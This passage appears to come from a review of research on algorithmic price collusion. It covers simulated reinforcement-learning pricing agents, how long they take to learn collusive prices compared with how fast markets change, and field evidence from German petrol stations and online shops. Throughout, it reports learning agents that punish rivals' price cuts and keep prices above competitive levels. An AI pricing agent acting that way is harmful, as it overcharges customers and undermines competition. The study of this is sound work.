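Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same two-firm market. Each agent has two networks, an actor that sets prices and a critic that estimates how valuable they are. In every period the agent goes through four steps:

1. The actor takes both firms' last prices and returns an average price and a spread. The agent draws its price from a bell curve with that average and spread, so it can charge any price in the allowed range, not just one of 15.
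2. The agent adds the prices and its profit to a replay buffer.
3. It draws 128 past periods at random from the buffer and adjusts the critic to fit them better.
4. It adjusts the actor towards prices that the critic rates more highly, while keeping the overall randomness of its prices near a target.

A Q-learning agent learns from each period once, while a soft actor-critic agent will have learned from period 10,000 about 200 times by period 50,000. The soft actor-critic agent also explores more selectively. Its target for randomness applies to the average over all situations, so it can price almost predictably where one price is clearly best and vary its prices more where it is still uncertain.

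The agents have no discount factor. Frick points out that a factor of 0.99 with half-hour periods would give profit a year from now a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷, while a factor very close to 1 causes numerical problems. The agents instead maximise their average profit per period over the long run. Leaving out the term for exploration, the critic estimates

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi-\bar{\pi}+v(s')\right]$$

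where π is this period's profit, π̄ is the long-run average and v(s′) is the value of the situation that follows. Suppose the average is 0.26, and a price cut earns 0.28 now and 0.23 in the next period before profits return to normal. The cut is worth 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so it is a mistake. Hettich used the same objective, after finding that a deep Q-learning agent with a discount factor kept oscillating even against a rival that followed a fixed rule.

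### How reliable was the faster collusion?

Frick ran 100 pairs of agents for a fixed 50,000 periods each, and longer runs showed the same pattern. Final profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and averaged about 30 per cent. If both firms charge the same price, a 30 per cent gain corresponds to a price of about 1.56, compared with about 1.77 for the 85 per cent gain in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment.

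Thirty-six per cent of the price cuts that Frick forced at the end of these runs were unprofitable. The paper's abstract gives this as 36 per cent of simulations, but the main text correctly gives it as a share of tested cuts. With two agents in each of 100 runs, there were 200 tests, and the reported confidence interval of 30 to 43 per cent is about as wide as one would expect from that many. With 100 tests, it would have been roughly 27 to 45 per cent.

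The difference matters because mutual best replies require both agents in a pair to be deterred. About 72 of the 200 cuts were unprofitable, so at most about 36 of the 100 runs could have ended in mutual best replies, and only if the unprofitable cuts always came in pairs. If the two agents' results were independent, both were deterred in only about 13 runs. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, over 90 per cent of comparable cuts were unprofitable. Frick's agents needed a small fraction of the time those simulations took, but they much less often learned to deter price cuts.

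The deterrence that did emerge seems fairly solid. When Frick repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods in a row, 83 per cent of them remained unprofitable. Rivals typically responded to a cut with one period of low prices, and then both agents raised their prices step by step. In one run that Frick mapped in full, prices recovered after small cuts, but after a large one they fell close to the Bertrand–Nash level and stayed there.

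When a price cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. Across all the tests at period 50,000, the median gain was 0.003 per cent, and a quarter of the cuts gained more than 0.017 per cent. These small gains don't show that the agents had nearly learned to collude properly, because the figures are averages over 100 periods, which makes a one-period gain look a hundred times smaller. If both firms charge 1.56 and one cuts to 1.51, it earns about 0.95 per cent more in that period. Even if the rival never reacted, the gain over 100 periods would be just under 0.01 per cent. The gains are small mainly because firms that price this close to the competitive level have little to gain from undercutting, whether or not they are punished for it.

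Adding firms slowed these agents much less than it would slow a Q-learning agent. With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25 per cent, and learning took about as long as with two. With four, it took about 100,000 periods before punishments made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

### When better information lowers prices

A program can also learn faster by working out what other prices would have earned, as the full-information learners of Bichler and colleagues did. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, tested this with two firms selling an identical product. It cost 2 to make, and buyers would pay up to 10. The agents had no memory, maximized only current profit and started with optimistic estimates of what each price would earn.

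Suppose an agent charges 7 while its rival charges 8, so it serves the whole market and earns 5. An agent that learns only from the price it charged updates only its estimate of what 7 earns. An agent that also considers other prices can work out that 7.90 would have earned 5.90 and 9 would have earned nothing, so it knows to charge just below 8. Its rival does the same, and they quickly undercut each other down to the competitive level.

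| What the agent updates | Median final price | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | About 4,600 periods |
| Every price, calculated exactly | 2.13 | About 105 periods |
| Other prices, knowing only that higher prices do not sell more | 2.13 | Within 500 periods |

On this price grid, 2.03 and 2.13 are both competitive prices. The agents in the last row have very little information, but if one sells nothing at 7, it also lowers its estimate for 9, because it would have sold nothing at that price either. This adjustment was enough to remove most of the markup, although the highest final price in 100 runs was still 3.84.

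The high prices in the first row were spurious collusion, and better information removed them. Agents that can punish each other might respond differently to better information. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave agents a memory and made them value future profit. Agents that updated their estimates for every price could then charge more than the competitive price, but they charged significantly less than agents that updated only the estimate for the price they had chosen. Asker and colleagues attribute some of the remaining markup to the threat of lower future profits, but found that much of the markup in these markets was unrelated to punishment.

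Frick's and Hettich's networks don't make this calculation. They change many estimates at once, but only by generalising from profits the agent actually earned. Knowing more about rivals may also have a different effect from knowing more about demand. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) studied agents that learn to model other agents' behaviour, and concluded that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common doubts about whether collusion is feasible in practice.

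### Neural-network agents that compete

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), by pairing each with a copy of itself. PPO adjusts its pricing rule in small steps and learns only from what the current rule has just done. Q-learning, deep Q-learning and soft actor-critic can also learn from prices they charged under older rules. The Q-learning agents ran for 2 million periods and the others for 200,000. The table shows the results of 50 runs per method in the standard test market.

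| Method | Competitive | Collusive | Firms' prices far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Deep Q-learning | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| PPO, choosing from a list of prices | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| PPO, any price in the range | 76% | 24% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues classified the runs by price alone and counted any average price above about 1.50 as collusive, so the column includes runs with anything from slightly raised prices to monopoly prices. The methods still clearly differ: PPO agents that could charge any price ended, on average, only 0.4 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Deng and colleagues think that PPO explores more effectively because its prices remain partly random while it learns, which helps it escape poor strategies.

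In Frick's market, however, PPO reached profit gains above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods. Those agents charged high prices whatever the rival did and had not learned to punish it for undercutting. A rival that kept learning should eventually discover that it can undercut such an agent. Deng and colleagues measured prices only after 190,000 periods, when the agents could already have discovered this, which may explain why the two studies disagree. But the studies also set up PPO differently, and testing this explanation would require running Frick's version for longer. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), which used a different market, both PPO and deep Q-learning agents were able to charge supracompetitive prices.

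The results also depended on the market. When the firms sold identical products, only the PPO agents that could charge any price ever reached the competitive level, and they did so in 46 per cent of runs. But this comparison is unfair to the agents that chose prices from a list, because their lowest profitable price was 0.07. Two firms charging that price have no reason to undercut each other, yet Deng and colleagues' threshold counts it as collusive. When each firm could serve only 60 per cent of the largest possible demand, no method reached the competitive level in any run.

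### Which design choices matter

Faster learning leads to collusion sooner only if the agents can learn how a rival responds to a price cut. If they mainly learn what other prices would earn right now, faster learning tends to remove high prices. The result also depends on other choices, such as how much past experience an agent uses. Hettich found that agents with small replay buffers priced near the competitive level, because their stored experience changed too quickly for them to work out the rival's strategy. Bingyan Han's *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (2021) found nearly the opposite for Q-learning. Prices came close to the competitive level when the agents replayed past experience at random, and rose again when they favoured the latest experience. The effect of a longer memory therefore seems to depend on the learning method.

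The price information an agent receives can affect its profit gain more than the length of the run does. With three firms, Hettich's agents had a profit gain of 30 per cent when they saw each firm's last price, but 57 per cent when they saw only the average, lowest and highest of those prices. With five firms, switching to these summary figures raised the profit gain from under 20 to 27 per cent. Extending the runs in which agents saw every firm's price to as many as 500,000 periods made no significant difference.

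The other firms' programs matter too. When Hettich added a third firm that copied the previous period's lowest price, the two learning agents still had a profit gain of 73 per cent, probably because a fixed rule is easy to learn.

Hettich also paired a deep Q-learning agent with a Q-learning agent. After 100,000 periods, the faster learner was undercutting the slower one and earning more than its share of monopoly profit, while its rival earned little more than it would have under competition. After a million periods, the slower agent had caught up, and the two colluded about as much as pairs using the same algorithm. A test that stopped at 100,000 periods would have shown the undercutting but not the later collusion.

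## What happens when the market changes faster than the agents learn?

Nearly all the learning times so far come from markets where costs, demand and the set of firms stayed the same. Real markets change, and an agent that needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn may not finish before its earlier experience is out of date.

The problem an agent is learning can change over time, which is called nonstationarity. Rivals change it as they explore and learn, but this effect fades once random choices have almost ended. The market can also change at any time, as when costs or demand shift or a firm enters or leaves. If this happens late, the agents may already have stopped exploring.

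### From periods to years

How much a market changes while agents learn depends on how long a period lasts.

| Number of periods | One minute each | One hour each | One day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 (Q-learning, average at the midpoint settings) | 1.6 years | 97 years | 2,300 years |
| 50,000 (Frick's soft actor-critic agents) | 35 days | 6 years | 137 years |
| 300 (language-model runs of Fish and colleagues) | 5 hours | 12 days | 10 months |

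With hourly prices, the Q-learning agents would have had to start in the 1920s to have settled by now.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

Frick cites Schwalbe (2018) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) for the objection that simulations this slow may tell us little about real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that collusion comes too late to matter for the agents' discounted profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything an agent earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to its total discounted profit, so agents that need at least 400,000 periods to learn would have to learn about 2,400 times faster for collusion to make a difference.

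This argument depends heavily on the discount factor. A firm that borrows at 5 per cent a year values next year's profit at about 0.95 of this year's, so a discount factor of 0.95 would suit a market with yearly periods. With hourly prices, the same firm's discount factor would be about 0.999994, and its horizon would be about 1.5 million periods by the formula in *Artificial Collusion*. However, Q-learning works badly with such a discount factor. In a simplified market with only two prices, den Boer and his co-authors found that the share of pairs ending in collusive strategies fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1.

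The wait in calendar time is harder to dismiss, and it can cost the agents profit. If the allowed prices are spread evenly around the competitive price, instead of lying mostly above it, two agents that choose at random earn over a fifth less than they would under competition. A rival with a better algorithm can also take advantage of a slow learner. Den Boer and his co-authors paired a Q-learning agent with Exp3, one of the bandit learners described earlier, at a discount factor of 0.9999. On a scale like that of Δ, but for discounted profit from the start of the run, the Q-learning agent scored 0.26 and Exp3 scored 0.62. Two Q-learning agents paired with each other scored 0.49 each.

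Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection, noting that profits rise long before the agents settle. But that rise can still take many years. For the two-price market, den Boer and his co-authors calculated when collusion first becomes possible. Two agents can sustain win-stay lose-shift, the strategy that restores high prices after a short price war, only once fewer than 29 per cent of their choices are random. The table shows when they reach that point on four exploration schedules, and how many pairs ended up with win-stay lose-shift or with permanent punishment.

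| β | Period when win-stay lose-shift becomes possible | With hourly prices | Pairs ending in collusive strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 14 years | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 17 months | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 7 weeks | 16% |
| 10⁻² | 123 | 5 days | 1% |

Faster exploration schedules move the starting point earlier but give the agents too little experience to learn the strategy. The thresholds for 15 prices are unknown, so these dates are only a rough guide to the standard market.

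Another reply is that periods are much shorter in some markets. Calvano and colleagues cite financial markets, where millions of interactions can occur within days or even hours. They add that their results don't carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently there and traders usually have less market power. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study trading programs that use reinforcement learning. According to the news site The Decoder, such programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively when markets were calm. In volatile markets, prices were too noisy for this, but the programs still earned high profits because they had all learned from bad experiences to avoid aggressive trading. The second result looks more like a shared failure to learn than like collusion in the strict sense.

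Q-learning may also be rare in practice, since the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that it is important or widespread in pricing. The objection is strong against Q-learning agents that start untrained in a shop that sets prices hourly, but weaker against faster algorithms and agents that did most of their learning before they entered the market.

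### Demand that varies at random

Calvano and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when demand varies, and they give the results in their online appendix. In each period, the appeal of buying nothing was low, normal or high, with equal probability, and the agents set their prices without knowing which. With the largest shocks, if both firms charge 1.78, the share of customers who buy is 64 per cent when that appeal is high, 83 per cent when it is normal and 93 per cent when it is low.

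| Size of shock | Profit gain | Pairs playing mutual best replies | Forced price cuts that were unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 51% | 92% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 43% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 34% | 84% |

Collusion weakened but survived. However, this tests noise more than change, because each shock lasts one period and is independent of the last. The best strategy is the same at the end of the run as at the beginning, and the agents only need more experience to average out the good and bad periods.

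*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* let the agents see whether demand was high or low before setting prices. Two firms sold an identical product, and each demand level was equally likely in every period. Patient agents mostly charged the same high price at both levels and punished price cuts. Agents with a medium discount factor charged less when demand was high, sometimes close to the competitive price, and kept prices up when demand was low.

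High demand can make collusion harder, as the earlier figures for the standard test market illustrate. Undercutting the monopoly price earned an extra 0.074, and one period of competitive prices afterwards cost 0.109. If the number of customers changes, the gain is proportional to today's number and the loss to tomorrow's. The one-period price war therefore deters undercutting only if tomorrow's market is at least 68 per cent as large as today's. This condition can fail during a temporary boom or at the start of a slump.

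Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) extended this reasoning to business cycles, in which demand changes gradually. They found that, at the same level of demand, prices should be lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. A seasonal market might therefore show price wars in autumn and high prices in spring even with fully trained agents. But the prediction applies to firms that understand the cycle. A Q-learning agent could behave this way only if the situations in its table included the season, which would multiply the number of entries.

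In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero (2021) extended Klein's turn-taking model by letting marginal costs vary. The agents still reached supracompetitive outcomes.

### Firms that enter and leave

Calvano and colleagues also simulated a market that alternated between two and three firms. In each period, the third firm entered or left with a probability of 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, so it stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. If firms set prices hourly, that is six weeks or 14 months.

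This disrupted collusion more than any other change tested. The profit gain fell to 58 per cent with the shorter stays and 57 per cent with the longer ones. With the shorter stays, most forced price cuts were profitable. The agents played mutual best replies in only 5 per cent of sessions with the shorter stays and 7 per cent with the longer ones.

If entry and exit did not hinder learning, one would expect a profit gain between the 64 per cent of three permanent firms and the 85 per cent of two. The actual figures are below both, so turnover seems to have made learning harder. Making the stays ten times longer did not help, perhaps because both rates of change were too fast for agents that need over a million periods to settle.

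The size of the table is at least as likely an explanation. The agents tracked whether the third firm had been present in the previous period, so each table needed about 54,000 entries to cover both cases. Calvano and colleagues did not slow the decline in exploration to match. Since the third firm is present only half the time, an entry for three firms gets about 0.6 purely random visits, compared with 25 for an entry in the two-firm market. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with much more exploration.

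### Can firms train their agents in advance?

A firm could avoid the long wait by training its agent in a simulated market before using it. DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo in this way, largely by having it play against itself. But the rules of Go are known and the same for every opponent, whereas a pricing agent has to coordinate with a particular rival in a market whose demand the firm knows only roughly.

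The first difficulty appeared in the experiment described earlier, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and the profit gain fell to about 20 per cent. Demand and costs had not changed, and every agent had already learned to collude with its old partner. Suppose one agent had settled at a price of 1.78 with its old partner and another at 1.85 with its own. When they meet, the second agent's rival appears to be undercutting it, so it responds with the low price it learned to use against its old partner. The first agent then faces an unfamiliar price too, and the two agents have learned incompatible ways of returning to high prices.

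The agents could recover without random exploration because, when a price earned less than expected, their estimate for it fell until another price looked better, so they still tried new prices for a while. Their original training took more than 1.5 million periods on average, whereas Calvano and colleagues plot the recovery over 40,000. With hourly prices, training in advance would shorten the wait from over 170 years to perhaps four or five, but a firm might have to repeat those years of relearning whenever its rival replaced its software. When Calvano and colleagues switched exploration back on, the new pairs reached 84 per cent, almost the original level.

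Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested both difficulties. They trained Q-learning agents in much the same market as Calvano and colleagues, but with 20 allowed prices, and then froze the agents' Q-tables to stop them learning. They then paired each agent with a rival from a different training run or placed it in a market with different demand or cost parameters. Collusion broke down in both tests and did not return, and the agents often charged competitive prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents keep learning, collusion recovered, but it took so many periods that they consider this unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

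Collusion carried over better when each agent could respond only to its own last price. These agents learn simpler patterns that depend less on a particular partner. But an agent that ignores its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so these high prices would probably count as collusion only in the broad sense. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate how they design their algorithms.

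*Artificial Collusion* raises the more basic problem that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. A simulator built on wrong demand estimates would train the agent for the wrong market. Advance training can still be useful because firms often have years of sales data, but those data are little help in predicting how customers will respond to prices the firm has never charged or how a rival's new program will react.

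### When costs change for good

The most realistic market change is probably a lasting shift in one firm's costs or demand, which Calvano and colleagues list among the cases they had not yet studied. They expect it to make collusion harder, because a firm that sees its rival cut its price cannot tell whether the rival's costs have fallen or the rival is trying to take its customers. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* found a similar problem when only one agent could see the level of demand. That agent charged less when demand was high, the other treated this as undercutting, and the resulting price wars kept prices low at both levels of demand.

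We can also use the Q-learning rule to work out how trained agents would react if both firms' costs changed. Suppose two agents have settled at 1.78 and no longer choose prices at random. Each earns 0.323 per period and estimates the value of charging this price at 6.46. If the cost of a unit then rises from 1 to 1.10, profit falls to 0.282 and the estimate starts to fall towards 5.63. The estimates for other prices don't change, because the agents aren't charging those prices. If the next-best price has an estimate 3 per cent below 6.46, the agent switches to it after about 35 periods. Its rival may respond with a price war, even though the agent wasn't trying to undercut it.

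If the cost instead falls to 0.90, the agents keep charging 1.78, even though the competitive price falls from 1.47 to 1.38. They now earn 0.364 at the old price, which raises their estimate of its value and gives them no reason to try another. Agents that have stopped exploring therefore try other prices only when their profit falls, which keeps prices high when costs fall.

A firm that expects its market to change would therefore want its agent to keep exploring. For this reason, *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) uses exploration that never fades. But continued exploration reduces collusion. In the two-price market of *Artificial Collusion*, agents that always made 10 per cent of their choices at random colluded substantially less than agents whose exploration faded. So the settings that produce the most collusion in a fixed market are poorly suited to a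 changing one.

*Beyond Human Intervention* argues, by contrast, that rapid market change used to hinder cartels, but that modern algorithms can analyse large amounts of data and adjust quickly. This is true of how fast a program can change a price once it has learned what to charge. But a Q-learning agent that can reprice within a second may still need years to learn that price.

### Comparing learning time with the pace of change

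A simple rule is to compare L, the number of periods the agents need to learn collusive prices, with M, the number of periods between market changes. If every change erased what the agents had learned, they would charge collusive prices for a fraction 1 − L/M of the time, or never if L exceeded M.

| Learning time | Hourly prices, yearly change | Hourly prices, change every ten years | Daily prices, yearly change |
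|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 periods | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50,000 periods | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| 40,000 periods (trained agents, new rival) | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 300 periods | 97% | 99.7% | 18% |

By this rule, only the language-model agents would have much time to collude in a market that changed every year. If they set prices once a day, even they would spend most of the year learning.

The rule is too crude to predict profits, however. In the market with entry and exit, the profit gain was still 57 or 58 per cent, although the rule predicts no collusion there. The third firm entered or left at least once every 10,000 periods on average, and the agents needed far longer than that to settle. But the market kept returning to the same two conditions, with and without the third firm, so the agents could add to what they had learned about each. Random demand shocks change the market in every period but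 disrupt collusion even less, because they average out.

The largest market changes do not necessarily disrupt collusion the most. A new rival destroys most of the collusion even though costs and demand stay the same, whereas a fall in costs may leave it intact. How long the agents take to learn also depends on when the change happens. A change may delay them a little if they are still exploring, but they may never adjust to it if exploration has ended.

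Prices can also end up above the competitive level without collusion. Suppose two agents have learned to charge the competitive price of 1.47 and have stopped exploring when unit cost falls from 1 to 0.90. Their profits rise, so they keep charging 1.47, which is now 0.09 above the competitive price. Measured against the new benchmarks, their profits give a Δ of 0.27, although both agents had learned to compete.

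## Is a similar delay seen in real markets?

In German markets with two competing petrol stations, margins rose clearly only about a year after both stations had apparently started using pricing software. This resembles the slow learning in simulations, but it is much harder to tell in real markets whether learning caused the delay.

The evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which used the prices of about 16,000 German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. These stations must report every price change within a minute, so rivals and their software can see a price cut almost at once.

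### Which stations used the software?

Stations do not disclose what software they use, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from prices. In the January 2021 version of the paper, they tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they looked for the week with the sharpest break in the station's behaviour. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

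This rule picked out 3,323 stations, or 21 per cent. More than half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time a trade magazine reported that such software had reached Germany. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine.

Some stations probably met the rule by chance. If the three breaks fell at unrelated times over two to three years, between a sixth and a quarter of stations would have two of them within four weeks. This is only a rough benchmark, because many stations had no significant break in some of the measures. The main results also held when the team shortened the window to two weeks or required matching breaks in diesel prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary that, for the later version, they dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added how strongly a station responded to crude oil prices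 and to the weather. About 20 per cent of stations again qualified.

A second problem is that well-managed stations may be more likely to buy software and also earn more. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. In effect, they divided the extra margin at stations whose brands had adopted widely by the extra adoption at those stations. Stations mislabelled by accident can make this estimate too high, because they shrink the measured difference in adoption.

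### How much did margins rise?

The average station earned 8.3 cents per litre over the wholesale price after tax. The table gives the 2021 estimates of how adoption changed this margin, with ranges of about two standard errors on either side. A market here is a postcode area.

| Stations | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
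| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with a rival in the postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

If the software only helped stations predict demand or follow wholesale prices, it should also have helped stations without rivals. Assad and colleagues found no significant gain at those stations and concluded that the software had softened competition. However, the uncertainty range for those stations includes the 0.9 cents that the others gained, which weakens the comparison.

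The two-station markets provide better evidence. Margins rose by 38 per cent where both stations adopted and did not rise where only one did. But the estimate is imprecise because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets.

The estimated rise in margins has changed between versions. Assad and colleagues reported 28 per cent in a 2020 draft. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 per cent for markets with two or three stations, and Ershov gave 30 per cent in a 2024 talk for the research institute MSI. In every version, margins rose only where every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

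### How long did the rise take?

The 2021 version splits the effect by the time since both stations in a two-station market had adopted.

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95% range | Change in the chance of answering a rival's cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | +6 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | +8 points |
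| Over a year | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 | +23 points |

Assad and colleagues say that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, but this timing depends on the threshold used for statistical significance. The estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise starting in the first year, and the last two ranges overlap so much that even the jump after a year is uncertain. Frick describes the later version of the paper as showing a gradual rise over a couple of years.

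Still, anyone who had evaluated the software after six months would have found no significant effect on margins. The results could also overstate the long-term effect, because margins may have fallen again after the data end in December 2018, less than two years after most stations adopted the software.

The stations' reactions changed sooner than their margins. Within six months they were more likely to answer a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting also became rarer. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more set the lower price on about 10 per cent of days. Assad and colleagues estimate that this share fell by 21 percentage points after a year. A share that starts at 10 per cent cannot fall that far, so these late estimates are very rough.

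They conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable. A quick reaction does make undercutting less profitable. If a rival responds after five minutes instead of an hour, the station that cut its price has a twelfth of the time to win extra customers. But a program can react quickly without having learned to.

### People can take years too

Petrol retailers without such software have been just as slow to coordinate prices. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 15 years of station prices in Perth, Australia, and found that coordinated pricing took about three years to develop. The largest firms led price rises and experimented with prices to create focal points, which are prices or patterns that each firm can expect the others to choose. Once established, coordinated pricing was very stable. Margins grew by up to 75 per cent, according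 to a discussion of the paper by Rahman (2016).

Getting rivals to follow price rises was probably the slow part. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes how Coles and BP raised their prices first and let smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, wait a few hours. The smaller retailers won extra customers in the meantime, which rewarded them for following.

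Even firms that can talk to each other may need years to raise prices. Assad and colleagues cite vitamin cartels of the 1990s that took several years to do so, and a similarly slow Canadian bread cartel. They present these cases as parallels to their own result, but the cases also weaken the inference that a delay is evidence of a learning algorithm. Managers at two German stations could have reached higher prices just as gradually, with the software only carrying out their decisions.

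Petrol margins can also rise quickly. ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) examines a German pricing rule that took effect on 1 April 2026 and led to one large price increase every day at noon. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, and the effect was strongest right after the rule took effect. So slow adjustment of pump prices cannot explain the slow rise after 2017.

### Was the software learning?

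Assad and colleagues reasoned that programs that have to learn to collude should have no effect on margins at first and then raise them. Margins should start high and perhaps fall later if the programs instead fail to learn how to compete. The German data fit the first pattern better, but other causes could also produce that pattern.

Staff need training to set the software's parameters and deal with errors. If the need for training caused the delay, margins should also rise late in markets with a single adopter. In those markets, the estimated change in the average margin was within 0.1 cents of zero in all three periods, so inexperience with the software is an unlikely explanation.

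Changed settings are harder to rule out as an explanation. Owners can give the software a minimum price or tell it to protect market share, and some settings may matter only when the rival also uses software. One provider says that 80 to 90 per cent of owners keep the default settings. Even then, if owners decide independently, at least one owner would have changed something in roughly 19 to 36 per cent of two-station markets.

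The delay could also come from a provider updating its software for every customer. Because so many stations adopted in mid-2017, "a year after adoption" mostly means "from mid-2018". Assad and colleagues controlled for changes that affected all markets in a given month, but an update that mattered only where both stations used the software would look the same as learning.

Adoption was gradual, and none of the five largest brands had reached 40 per cent of its stations by the end of 2018. The delay is measured from when both stations in an area had adopted, so gradual adoption can't explain it directly. But drivers can cross a postcode boundary to fill up, so two adopters might have been unable to raise their prices until stations just outside their area had adopted too. In simulations with Q-learning, Yongzhi Xu found that staggered adoption did not prevent high prices, and that prices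 rose weakly after the first firm adopted.

Finally, developers may have written the software to follow rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows that simple rules that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. In their model, this can happen when only one firm has the better technology, but Assad and colleagues found no significant change in a station's margin after its rival adopted the software. Brown and MacKay also show that fast algorithms at every firm can support collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies, which the German data do not rule out. Such rules would explain why stations began responding to price cuts so soon, but not, by themselves, why margins rose later. Owners may have needed time to discover that they could safely charge more.

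### Why the timescales do not match

A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year. After that many price changes, a Q-learning agent in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues would still choose 99 per cent of its prices at random, and it would need hundreds of thousands more periods to settle.

Assad and colleagues reconcile the simulated and real delays by assuming that a simulated period lasts a few minutes, so that 500,000 periods take at least a year. Even one-minute periods would add up to 347 days. But the stations changed their prices far less often than every few minutes.

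The software may have needed less experience. Clark and Ershov explain that these programs start by training on past prices, sales and costs. A brand could also pool what its stations learn, and 500 stations would produce about 1.6 million price changes a year. That would be enough data for a slow learner, although simulated agents trained with one rival often failed to collude well with another.

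It is also unclear whether the programs could learn to collude at all. Assad and colleagues examined a published description of software from the Danish firm a2i Systems. The software uses a neural network to predict results from prices, traffic and other conditions, then sets prices to meet the station's goals. The description does not mention exploration, and Assad and colleagues consider the software closer to passive learning, in which a program adapts to how rivals have behaved. Passive learners that maximise only current profit cannot reach collusive equilibria, though a program that plans a sequence of prices might.

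Even the software's supplier is uncertain. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it was never active in Germany.

### What data would separate the explanations?

Assad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would at least show whether neighbouring stations use the same program. Explaining the delay would also require dated records of software installations, settings and updates, and of prices that staff overrode.

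| Cause of the delay | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The program learns | Margins rise while the settings and software version stay the same |
| Owners change settings | Margins rise soon after those changes |
| The provider updates the software | Margins rise at many stations on the same date, however long they have used it |
| Nearby stations adopt later | Margins rise as each neighbour installs the software |
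| Fixed rules follow rivals | The program answers price cuts in the same way from the first day |

An experiment would be more convincing. A provider could turn off the program's learning at randomly chosen pairs of stations but leave the program running. If margins rose just as much at those pairs as at the others, learning would not be the cause.

### Online shops and other firms

In online retail, pricing software can lower prices at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. The companies behind these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to get competitors to raise theirs too, and Musolff found that these strategies work.

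A study that ended soon after sellers adopted the tools could therefore have concluded that the tools were good for customers. The later price rises did not depend on the software learning anything, because its designers had worked out how to avoid a price war.

Prices may also stay low. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found lower prices on Amazon where algorithm use and customers' search costs were both high.

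*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used job advertisements to identify firms across the wider economy that had adopted AI pricing. The working-paper version reports that adopters' markups, sales, employment and assets grew faster. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt, so the software may not have caused all of this growth. The paper's model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about its demand can also reproduce the pattern. Higher markups after adoption are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless, as in the German study, they depend on what rivals do.

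### Language models in the field

There seems to be no published field study of how prices change after competing firms hand pricing to language models, though firms are starting to use them. Fisher (2025) writes that pricing agents built on language models are increasingly popular because they are cheaper and more accessible than other models. Fish and colleagues report that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

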